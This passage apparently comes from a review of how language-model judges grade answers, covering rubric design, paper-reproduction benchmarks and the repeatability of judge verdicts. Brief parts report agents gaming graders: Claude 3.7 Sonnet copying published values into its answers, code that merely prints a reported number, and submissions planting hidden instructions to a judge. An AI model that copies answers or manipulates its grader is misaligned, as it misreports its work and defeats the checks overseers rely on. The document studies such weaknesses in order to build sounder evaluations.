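Farrow and colleagues also measured how much the fact-checking criteria contribute. They used 490 pairs of right and wrong medical answers from an existing dataset, with detailed rubrics in which 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. They calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher, counting ties as half. On the hardest pairs, removing the fact-checking criteria lowered this share from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

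If the ties refer to the same pairs, we can calculate that the right answer scored higher in about 77% of the hard pairs with the full rubric, but in only 47% without the fact-checking criteria. Detailed criteria therefore prevented many ties, but by the same calculation, the wrong answer still scored higher in about 19% of the hard pairs with the full rubric.

Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but only for errors that someone had anticipated. Checking claims against retrieved documents caught some of the others. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, so a benchmark that used them would need to measure how often they penalize correct answers.

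A judge's verdict may also depend too little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the criterion and keeping the answer the same. The verdict reversed as expected for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA.

These figures probably overstate the problem. An answer that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it, so the judge should give the same verdict on both. Even so, the low rates suggest that the judge often rated how good the answer seemed instead of checking whether it met the criterion. Such a judge could still react strongly to the reversed statements in *RubricRobustness*, because those statements make an answer worse by almost any standard.

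A score should also stay the same when an edit doesn't change the meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a set of tests with code from the research organization RAND, includes both edits that damage an answer and edits that preserve its meaning. In early experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was consistently reliable, and changes in formatting, wording or length alone could cause a failure. A lower score after an answer is damaged is therefore better evidence that the judge detected the damage if harmless edits to the same answer don't change its score.

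### One rubric or many small questions

A judge that misses a wrong number when it reads a whole rubric might catch it if asked about each criterion separately. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compares the two approaches. In the simpler one, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a score in a single call. In the other, it gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion in a separate call, and a program adds up the verdicts.

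They used both on two sets of biology tasks with expert scores. One contains 48 answers to questions about laboratory techniques, with 1 to 22 items per question. The other contains records of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence. The table gives the average difference from the expert score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | Techniques, one call | Techniques, item by item | DNA orders, one call | DNA orders, item by item |
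|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On the questions about techniques, splitting the rubric helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA orders, splitting made every judge less accurate.

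For two other sets, student essays and responses to harmful requests, a model turned the rubric into a small tree of weighted criteria. Using this tree increased the error for all five judges on both sets. GPT-4.1's error rose only from 0.134 to 0.136 on the essays, but from 0.098 to 0.235 on the responses to harmful requests.

The results for the trees are weak evidence against splitting itself, because the model also reworded the criteria and a program tuned their weights on 85 artificial examples. Dev and colleagues think the weights fitted those examples too closely. The experts had also given each essay a single overall score, and a judge that does the same may match their scores more easily.

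Dev and colleagues recommend a single call as the default, and their results support this for estimating a total score. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards* similarly found that, for training, a judge that considered the whole rubric and gave one score was consistently more effective than a formula that combined separate verdicts. Such a judge can give an answer with the wrong capital a low score regardless of its heading, but nobody can see how much weight the judge gave to the city.

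An accurate total doesn't show that the judge noticed a wrong number, because opposite errors can offset each other, as they did in the thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. If every criterion is worth one point, a judge that misses the wrong value of 42 kJ and also unfairly withholds a method point would score as perfect on RAND's measure, while a judge that catches the wrong value but makes the same mistake about method would score as less accurate. RAND's results therefore don't conflict with Rao and Callison-Burch's advice to assess criteria separately, which aims at accurate verdicts on each criterion.

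Splitting criteria can also change their weights. If a rubric has four criteria for method and one for the result, all equally weighted, the result is worth 20% of the score. If each method criterion is split in two and all the weights stay equal, the result is worth 11%. Benchmarks that score reproduced research can avoid this by arranging the criteria in a weighted tree, where splitting one branch doesn't change the weights of the others.

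Combining criteria can also distort a score. If a single criterion requires both the right formula and a final value of 4.2 kJ, the 42 kJ answer gets no credit for its correct formula. If the criterion accepts either one, the answer gets full credit despite the wrong value. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) looked for flaws of this kind in the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. It predicts that its two types of combined criteria move scores in opposite directions. The number of such criteria it found depended heavily on which model searched for them.

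If a program checks the final value outside the rubric, the rubric's author can split or combine the method criteria without changing the weight of the final value.

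## Scoring reproductions of published papers

Several benchmarks give an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code, a published paper or a description of its methods and ask it to reproduce the results. A wrong number should be easy to catch because the paper reports the right one. It also matters more than in an exam, since a reproduction that reaches a different value hasn't confirmed the published one. But the benchmarks score results so differently that a submission with the same wrong value can lose all its credit or almost none.

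### A tree of yes-or-no criteria

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers without the original code. Later benchmarks are often compared with it. For each paper, the benchmark's developers and one of the paper's authors spent several weeks writing a rubric. Together the rubrics contain 8,316 yes-or-no criteria.

Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper, and the branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The judge marks only the smallest requirements, as 1 or 0. Each requirement above them gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the final score. The weights reflect how important a part is to the paper, which may differ from how hard it is to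 reproduce.

A criterion's share of the final score is the product of the shares along its path through the rubric. If the results make up 20% of the top level and the headline value makes up half of the results, the criterion for the headline value is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

There are three kinds of criteria. The table adds up the numbers that Starace and colleagues give for each paper.

| Kind of criterion | What the submission must contain | Number | Share of all criteria |
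|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Source code that correctly implements a step | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | A step that ran when the evaluators ran the submission | 4,076 | 49% |
| Result | Output that agrees with a finding in the paper | 566 | 7% |

The share of criteria that grade results ranges from about 1% for one paper (22 of 1,963) to 41% for another (71 of 172). These shares are based on counts, and the shares by weight could differ. GPT-4o's scores give a rough idea of the weights because nearly all its credit came from code. It earned 7.7% of the credit for code, 0.1% for execution and none for results, and its overall score was 4.1%. This would fit if the code criteria carried a little over half the weight on average.

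Starace and colleagues point out that the result criteria would be enough in principle, because reproducing a paper means matching its results. They added the other two kinds so that incomplete attempts would earn partial credit. In their main experiment in 2025, the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall but earned only 0.7% of the credit for results, so almost every agent would have scored zero on the result criteria alone.

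A cheaper version of the benchmark keeps only the code criteria and never runs the code. A wrong result therefore can't lower the score, just as it can't under the rubric that gives all ten points to method. Scores on this version correlated only weakly with scores on the full one (0.48 for OpenAI's o1).

Even a result criterion may not require a particular number. One such criterion requires only that removing a component from a forecasting method lower its average score in every setup. According to the instructions given to agents, graders will look for the paper's general trends and allow a "reasonable margin of error". The instructions don't define "reasonable", so the judge largely decides what counts. An effect that is 30% too small still has the right direction, so it could meet a criterion about the trend.

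The evaluators run the submitted code on a fresh machine to make sure it produces the results. When the judge marks a result criterion, it sees only the output from that run, not the source code. A program that just prints the published value might therefore pass that criterion, although it should lose the credit for code.

### How the judge compared with human graders

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one of these submissions. The automatic judge, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, costs about $66 per submission. It grades each criterion separately, using the paper and the files it has ranked as most relevant.

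Starace and colleagues tested the judge on partial reproductions of five papers, for which people had marked every criterion. They measured agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of criteria that both the judge and the human mark as met, FP the number that only the judge marks as met, and FN the number that only the human marks as met. An F1 of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives averages over the papers.

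| Judge | Code | Execution | Result | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

All four models did best on result criteria. The judge marks a result by comparing output with a published finding, but to mark code it has to predict whether a program is correct without running it. Some result criteria may also have been easy because the submission produced no output for them.

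The F1 score of 0.94 comes from only five papers, and F1 treats false positives and false negatives alike, so it doesn't show how many wrong results the judge accepted. The judges date from early 2025, and newer models may do better. If the figure is roughly right, though, a wrong value in this benchmark is more likely to have little effect on the score because the result criteria carry little weight than because the judge misses the error.

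### Tolerances set by the papers' authors

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scores answers with a program instead of a language model. It divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, each with one or more numbers as its answer. An author of each paper usually wrote its tasks. The authors also set tolerances to allow for small differences between equally correct methods, such as those due to random sampling. The program checks whether each value is within its tolerance, and the agent gets credit for a task only if all the values are.

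Some tasks require a single number, such as the count of stars that meet four conditions (864,268), while others require several. One task in an extension of the benchmark requires the positions of three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses, each given as a middle value and two limits, for a total of nine numbers. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each number right would get all nine right only 39% of the time if its errors were independent. In practice, one mistake often affects several numbers, so the success rate would probably be higher.

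Good work can score zero under this rule. In one task, o3 had to compare models of increasing complexity and calculate how well the data supported each one. Support should rise quickly to a peak and then fall slowly as the models become too complex. o3 found this pattern but put the peak in the wrong place because its formula differed from the paper's. The expert who reviewed the attempt wrote that it had replicated the "spirit" of the task. A rubric with method criteria would probably have given it partial credit. However, the paper states the correct formula, so the wrong values came from o3's mistake and not from a gap in the paper's description.

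A check of the final number also can't distinguish a value that the agent calculated from one that it copied. Ye and colleagues therefore removed the relevant values from the papers, and the seven models they tested scored between 14% and 22%. When they left the values in, the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19% to 46% in a single run, because it often copied the published answers. When models had to guess the answers without running any code, they were right less than 9% of the time.

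### Letter grades for the cells of a table

A tolerance treats a value just outside it the same as one that is completely wrong. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, instead grade each number by how far it is from the published one. For each of 48 social science papers, their agents get the original data, a description of the methods, and the results tables with all numbers removed. The agents write code to fill in the tables, and a program grades every cell.

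| Difference from the published value | Grade |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | A |
| 2 to 20% | B |
| 20 to 40% | C |
| 40 to 60% | D |
| More than 60%, or wrong sign | E |
| No number | F |

These limits are the same for every kind of number, although a 30% difference can mean very different things. Suppose a paper estimates an effect of 0.10 with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.04. A reproduction that finds 0.07 gets a C, but the difference is less than one standard error. If the paper analyzed 10,000 people and the reproduction analyzed 7,000, the sample size also gets a C, even though the agent must have used the wrong data. Kohler and colleagues therefore also compare estimated effects in units of the published standard error. For the best agent, more than 80% of the effects were within 1.96 standard errors of the originals.

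Large errors all get the same grade, so a value ten times too large gets an E, just like one that is 70% too large. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the results, but it also hides how serious those errors are.

The program averages the grades within each table, then averages the table grades within each paper. The 48 papers contain 14,214 cells in 222 tables, or about 300 cells per paper, so in a typical paper the cell with the headline result counts for roughly 0.3% of the grade. The average is a reasonable measure of how well an agent reproduces whole tables, but it barely depends on whether the agent got the main result right.

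### Cells left out of the average

A missing number gets an F under this scheme. If the average left out missing cells instead, an agent could raise its grade by reporting only the numbers it was sure of. Suppose an A is worth five points, an F zero, and the other grades are evenly spaced between them. One agent gets As on four of ten cells and leaves the other six empty. Another fills in all ten and gets eight As and two Cs. When empty cells count as Fs, the first agent averages 2.0 and the second 4.6. If empty cells are left out, the first agent's average rises to 5.0, while the second's stays at 4.6.

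Unfinished tasks can change how models rank on *ReplicationBench*. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest score of the seven models, 0.14, but completed only 61% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest, 0.22, and completed 88%. Dividing each score by the share of tasks completed gives a rough score for completed tasks only, which is 0.23 for o4-mini and 0.25 for Claude. This moves o4-mini from last place to second.

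Cells can also go missing before an agent starts work. Kohler and colleagues used a language model to extract the published tables, and left about 8% of them out of the analysis because the extraction had failed. This could make the grades slightly too high if the omitted tables are unusually hard to reproduce, or slightly too low if they are unusually easy, but it doesn't reward any agent for leaving cells empty.

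### Fixed checks with a judge for the rest

A program can compare two numbers but can't easily check whether a simulation represents the right physical system. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) therefore uses both a program and a judge. The benchmark has 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, with a total of 3,168 criteria.

After an agent submits its work, the evaluators delete all its output, rerun its code without internet access, and score only the new output. Ordinary code checks whatever a program can decide, such as file formats, units, consistency between numbers, and whether values are within the task's tolerances. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judges the criteria that need knowledge of the field. It receives the rubric, the new output, and reference results from an expert's reproduction. Agents have access to the published values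 in the paper but not to the tolerances.

With this division, a persuasive report can't make a wrong value count as correct. Wu and colleagues also tested their graders on deliberately faulty submissions, including some with hidden instructions to the judge. In other tests, they corrupted a single number and checked that only the criteria that depended on it lost credit.

The fixed checks cover only some of the criteria, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many they leave to the judge or how often the judge agrees with human experts. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also marks the work of an agent built on the same model. This could favor that agent, since Krumdick and colleagues found that judges more often accepted wrong answers they had written themselves.

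The final score is a weighted average from 0 to 1, with partial credit possible on each criterion. A task counts as fully reproduced if the total is strictly above 0.9. An agent that refuses a task or submits nothing scores zero unless there is a substitute submission.

Wu and colleagues also report separate scores for modeling, execution and validation. Validation includes analyzing the output and checking that the numbers support the paper's claim. The average scores across ten agents were 62.7% for modeling, 61.8% for execution and 42.9% for validation. In one task, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran every required simulation of a device that couples light into an optical chip, and got full credit for execution. It got only 41.9% for validation, partly because one of the coupling values was far too low. A single total would not have shown that the agent ran the right kind of simulation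 but got a wrong result.

### One submission under four rules

Suppose a paper reports that a new window coating reduces heat loss by 20 watts. An agent writes sound code that runs without errors and matches every other number in the paper, but it finds a reduction of only 14 watts, which is 30% too low. The agent may not be to blame, because the paper might have left out a setting that affects the result. Kohler and colleagues traced most of the errors in their study to papers that didn't describe their methods fully.

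For the tree of criteria, we assume that code carries 50% of the weight, execution 30% and results 20%, and that the headline value makes up half of the results weight. For the letter grades, we assume a table with 20 cells and the same five-point scale as before. For the rule with fixed checks, we assume that the headline value affects only one criterion, with a weight of 0.08.

| Scoring rule | Treatment of the 14 watts | Score |
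|---|---|---|
| *PaperBench* | The judge decides whether it is close enough | 90% if rejected, 100% if accepted |
| *ReplicationBench* | Wrong, unless the tolerance is at least 6 watts | 0 for the task |
| Kohler and colleagues | Grade C | 4.9 out of 5 for the table |
| *PaperBenchX* | A fixed check rejects it | 0.92, which counts as full reproduction |

Only one of the four rules gives the submission a low score, and under that rule the agent could still earn credit for other tasks from the same paper. The judge's accuracy matters only in the first row, where it can change the score by ten points. In the other rows, a program catches the error every time, and the score depends on how the rule treats the error.

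A larger error would change little. If the agent had reported 200 watts, the cell would get an E instead of a C, and the average for the table would fall from 4.9 to 4.8. The score in the last row would still be 0.92. A judge would be more likely to reject the value under the first rule, but this would still lower the score by only 10%.

### A failed result above the threshold

The 0.92 in the example follows from the arithmetic, but *PaperBenchX* doesn't list the weights of individual criteria, so it is unclear whether any of its tasks has a result criterion with a weight of 0.08. Readers can check the public rubrics of 12 of the 93 tasks for such a case. The other tasks are hidden so that developers can't train on them.

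The published figures show that a weight of 0.08 would be large for a single criterion. Half of the tasks have at least 38 criteria, and with 38 criteria the average weight is about 0.026. An agent could fail three criteria of average weight, pass the rest, and still score about 0.92.

In a real task, however, a wrong headline value would probably fail more than one criterion, because the rubric may separately grade the value, its agreement with a second calculation, and the conclusion that depends on it. The averages for the three stages suggest that validation carries about two-thirds of the total weight. If so, an agent that did everything else perfectly would need about 85% of the validation credit to score above 0.9.

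In a task about a smartphone antenna, two agents ran the simulations and matched several secondary results but missed the central one. They scored 43.5% and 41.3%, far below the passing threshold. Across all tasks, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, but only 53 of them counted as full reproductions. Wu and colleagues describe no submission that passed with a wrong central value, but the scoring rule allows it. Requiring a correct central value to pass would prevent this.

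### One target and a cut-off of eight

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) covers 100 machine learning papers and selects one result from each before any agent starts. For one paper, the agent has to classify satellite images with 79.42% accuracy, within a stated tolerance. The agent can see this value in the paper, so the grading also has to establish where the agent's own number came from.

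A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits each attempt and gives it a whole-number score from 0 to 10. It treats the agent's report as unverified, traces each number back to the run that produced it, and can recalculate a result from the saved output. An agent may use any method that is faithful to the paper. An attempt that scores 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and one that scores 6 or more counts as at least a partial result. If the auditor reports a serious violation, such as a number copied from the paper, a program sets the score to zero.

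The window coating submission would probably not count as reproduced under this rule, because 14 watts would be outside any ordinary tolerance around 20. It might still count as a partial result.

The success rates depend heavily on the cut-off. For 33 of the papers, the authors had released their code and data but not the trained model. The agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced the result for nine of them (27%), but it scored at least 6 on 22 (67%). With a cut-off of 6, it would also have lost first place to Muse Spark 1.2, which reached that score on 23.

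Three human graders checked the auditor by scoring the 396 attempts that had started, with one grader per attempt. They used the same rubric and didn't see the auditor's scores. The auditor and the humans agreed with an F1 of 0.82 on whether the agent had reproduced the result.

An F1 of 0.82 is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 22 false positives among the 73 attempts that the auditor counted as reproduced. If all its errors were false negatives, the humans accepted all 73 and about 32 more. If all its errors were false positives, the humans accepted only about 51 of the 73 and rejected the rest. Salunkhe and colleagues note that this F1 is close to the 0.83 that Starace and colleagues found for their judge, but each false positive in *RECLAIM* counts as a complete success rather than as one criterion among hundreds.

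## The same judge grading the same answer again

With a cut-off such as the eight out of ten in *RECLAIM*, a one-point change in the judge's score can change whether the whole attempt passes, so it matters whether the judge would give the same score again. Grading the answer a second time may catch a wrong number that passed by chance, but not one that the judge passes every time.

### Two measures of repeatability

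The flip rate is the share of repeated runs that disagree with the judge's most common verdict:

F = 1 − max(n₁, n₂, …) / N

Here N is the number of runs, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the number of times the judge gave each verdict. If a judge accepts the wrong answer of 42 kJ in seven of ten runs, its flip rate is 30%. A judge that rejects the answer in seven of ten runs has the same flip rate, even though its usual verdict is right.

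Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement across any number of runs and corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between runs on the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement expected after randomly shuffling all the verdicts among the answers. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect", the disagreement between two runs is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it can be the squared difference, so that 3 against 9 counts 36 times as much as 3 against 4.

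Correcting for chance can greatly change the measured agreement. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers twice and repeats its verdict on 90 of them. If half of all its verdicts are "correct", shuffled verdicts would differ half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. If 95% of its verdicts are "correct", shuffled verdicts would differ only 9.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. In the second case, the judge rejected ten answers in only one of the two runs and rejected none in both. The 90% repeat rate alone would not reveal this, which matters when wrong numbers are rare.

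### Lowering the temperature

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, which included writing, coding, reasoning and mathematics. The models made each choice 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. Both answers were usually good, which makes this a hard test of repeatability.

| Judge | Average flip rate at temperature 1 | Average flip rate at temperature 0 | Median at temperature 1 | Highest at temperature 1 |
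|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% | 6% | 56% |

The judges were consistent on most tasks but very inconsistent on a few. Each had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. A flip rate of 56% means that the most common verdict came up in only 44% of the runs, which is possible because the judges had three verdicts to choose from, including a tie.

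Temperature works by changing the odds between possible outputs. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. For each possible next token i it computes a number zᵢ, and it picks that token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose a judge replies with a verdict only and accepts 42 kJ with probability 0.6 at temperature 1, which is odds of 3 to 2. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to 9 to 4, and raises the probability to 0.69. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 1. The judge is now perfectly consistent, but it accepts the wrong number in every run instead of in 60% of them. If it had started at 0.4, it would end up rejecting the number every time.

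Yagubyan's design may have affected the comparison in two ways. The order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so a judge that favors whichever answer comes first could change its choice even if its own judgments involved no randomness. The flip rate also tends to be lower with fewer runs. A judge equally likely to choose either answer would average a flip rate of about 44% over 50 runs but 38% over ten. That difference can explain only a small part of the drop.

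Verdicts also vary with the wording of the prompt, and repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal this. When Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten of the tasks, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases.

### Variation that remains at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should give identical verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini's choices still varied on seven of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan thinks the likely cause is the way the provider's computers do the arithmetic, but did not test this.

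Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model adds up many thousands of numbers for each token. The order can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing at the same time, which the user can't control.

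Such differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. A judge that writes a long explanation before its verdict therefore has more chances to diverge than one that replies with a single number.

In *Reliability without Validity*, 16 judges compared the same pairs of answers three to five times at temperature 0. The researchers turned off caching because returning a stored reply to a repeated prompt would make any judge look perfectly repeatable. Agreement between runs averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect correctness.

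Choosing a judge only by its agreement between runs can favor a less accurate one. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between runs on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but it chose the answer in the same position in about 69% of comparisons there. Its agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as repeatable, at 0.977, and had a kappa of 0.84 on JudgeBench.

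### Regrading with and without randomness

If lowering the temperature can make a judge repeat a wrong verdict, allowing some randomness and taking a vote might work better. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested this with three open-weight judges on two separate tasks: deciding whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and choosing the better of two conversations. The judges did each task three times at a temperature of 0.6. The accuracy figures in the table are balanced accuracies for the summaries, in percent.

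| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

No judge reached an alpha of 0.8. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. Increasing the number of runs to as many as ten did not noticeably change alpha, as expected, since extra runs make the measurement of the variation more precise but don't reduce the variation itself.

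The majority vote was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that removing the randomness makes the judges less accurate, but the evidence for this is weak because the losses, 0.2 to 0.7 points, were no larger than the typical variation between runs of the same judge. The vote's advantage over a run without randomness is clearer, at 1.4 to 3.0 points. One possible reason is that the most likely line of reasoning doesn't always lead to the verdict the judge reaches most often.

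These gains show that some of the judges' errors were due to chance. After the vote, Qwen3's balanced accuracy was still only 80.6%.

### Essay marks that repeat and are still wrong

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a larger study, separates the two kinds of error more clearly. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores. Twelve judges each marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They marked every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7.

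The marks were highly repeatable. Sunkavalli measured this with a coefficient that is 1 when repeated marks are identical and falls as the variation between runs grows relative to the differences between essays. Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two.

But some judges gave much higher marks than others. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below it. This 219-point gap does not show up in the correlations with the human marks, which were similar for all twelve judges, between 0.47 and 0.56.

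Sunkavalli also divided the variation in the marks by source. About 60% came from differences between the essays, 32% from differences between the judges, including their different reactions to particular essays, and 8% from differences between runs. Repeating the grading can reduce only the variation between runs, so even an unlimited number of runs would remove a fifth of the variation that did not come from the essays.

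Changing the temperature did little to correct the marks. Setting it to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but the average mark changed by no more than nine points out of 1,000 for any of the 11 judges tested. Sunkavalli describes the judges as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction".

The size of the judges' error is less certain. The Portuguese reference marks come from websites that correct practice essays, and each essay has only one set of marks, so the true level could be somewhat higher or lower. The gap between the judges doesn't depend on that reference. A second set of 1,400 English essays allowed a firmer test because it had marks from two trained raters. On three of its four groups, even the best judge was further from a human rater's marks than the two raters were from each other.

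Eleven of the twelve judges graded the Portuguese essays too harshly. The study is therefore good evidence that repeated grading does not remove bias, but it gives no reason to expect overly generous scores.

Human marks can correct part of the bias. Sunkavalli compared each judge with the human marks on 100 essays and shifted all its marks by the average difference. This reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. Amazon's Nova Lite was one of the harshest judges. At a cut-off of 600, the correction reduced the essays it failed despite a passing human mark from 56% to 10% of all essays, but increased those it passed despite a failing human mark from 1% to 16%.

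A repeat run must also use the same version of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks were on average 133 points lower than version 4.5's. A developer who regraded the same essays after the update would see a large change, and averaging the old and new marks would mix two scales.

### Steady averages over unsteady scores

A benchmark's overall result can look much more reliable than the individual scores behind it. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 1,000 scientific figures as editable slides, using ten combinations of model, software and method. GPT-5.4 scored each of the resulting 10,000 slides three times on a 100-point rubric.

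The average for each combination moved by at most 0.4 points between runs, while the score of a single slide typically varied by about three points. Averages vary less because independent errors partly cancel out. If single scores vary by about three points, an average over 1,000 slides should vary by about 3/√1000, or 0.1 points. The averages moved somewhat more than this, so the judge may have scored slightly higher overall in some runs than in others.

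This steadiness helps when a benchmark compares whole systems, but it is little evidence that any one score is reliable. When the scores of two slides differed by less than two points in a single run, the judge's preference matched the human preference only 46.7% of the time. Averaging the three runs raised agreement across all score differences from about 72% to 75%, according to a calculation from the published breakdown.

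A steady average may also be too high or too low. A second judge, Qwen3.6-27B, ranked the same ten combinations almost exactly as GPT-5.4 did, but its averages were 6.5 to 14.1 points higher. Neither judge's repeat runs could show which judge's averages were closer to the truth.

A judge's false-positive rate can stay steady across runs even when its verdicts on individual answers change. In a constructed example, one judge accepts each of 1,000 wrong values with probability 0.1, independently in each run. About 100 pass each time, but any two runs share only about ten of them. Another judge accepts the same 100 values every time. Both have a false-positive rate of about 10%, but repeating the grading would greatly help only with the first judge's errors. Telling the two judges apart requires comparing their verdicts on individual answers across runs.

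### A newer judge that rarely changes its answer

Some newer models give the same reply when they reread a record far more often than older ones do. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave judges records of two AI agents trying to fix software bugs. Each judge had to name the first mistaken step or reply that there was no mistake. The judges read 20 of each agent's records three times. The table shows how many of those 20 got the same reply every time, and how often a judge reported a mistake in ten records of successful attempts, which it read once.

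| Judge | Same reply, first agent | Same reply, second agent | Mistake reported in a success, first agent | Mistake reported in a success, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| o3 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The records often contain dozens of steps, so giving the same reply three times is much harder than repeating a verdict of right or wrong. The low figures for o3 don't mean that it would change its verdict on most numerical answers.

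The two most consistent judges also reported the most mistakes in successful attempts. Shen and colleagues count these reports as false alarms, although an agent can make a real mistake and recover from it. For the failed attempts, they used a more direct test, restarting the agent many times from just before and just after a step that a judge had named and comparing how often it succeeded. For the first agent, the success rate did not fall at 30 of the 46 steps that GPT-6 Astra named, or at 26 of the 34 that o3 named. GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent than o3 but only slightly better on this test.

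### What a majority vote does to a wrong number

None of these studies measured how often a judge repeats its verdict on a wrong numerical value. The Durham physics study did repeat runs on numerical answers, but with only one judge. Three of Yagubyan's 29 tasks are mathematical, and MT-Bench and JudgeBench include some mathematics, but the published averages mix it with other subjects. The remaining evidence comes from summaries, essays, figures and software. Applying the results from studies other than Durham to wrong numbers is therefore an inference. Verdicts on numbers could be steadier than marks for essays, because a value is either within the tolerance or outside it, but they could be less steady if the judge has no reference answer and must redo the calculation each time.

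The effect of a vote follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts a particular wrong number with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, so that the random choices in one don't affect another. The judge's lasting misunderstandings are already part of p. A majority of three accepts the number if two or three runs do, which happens with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

| Chance of acceptance in one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
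|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |

A majority vote across repeated runs removes an error that the judge makes occasionally but keeps one that it makes most of the time. In the thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, for example, the judge gave an undeserved half point in six of ten runs, so a majority vote would have confirmed it.

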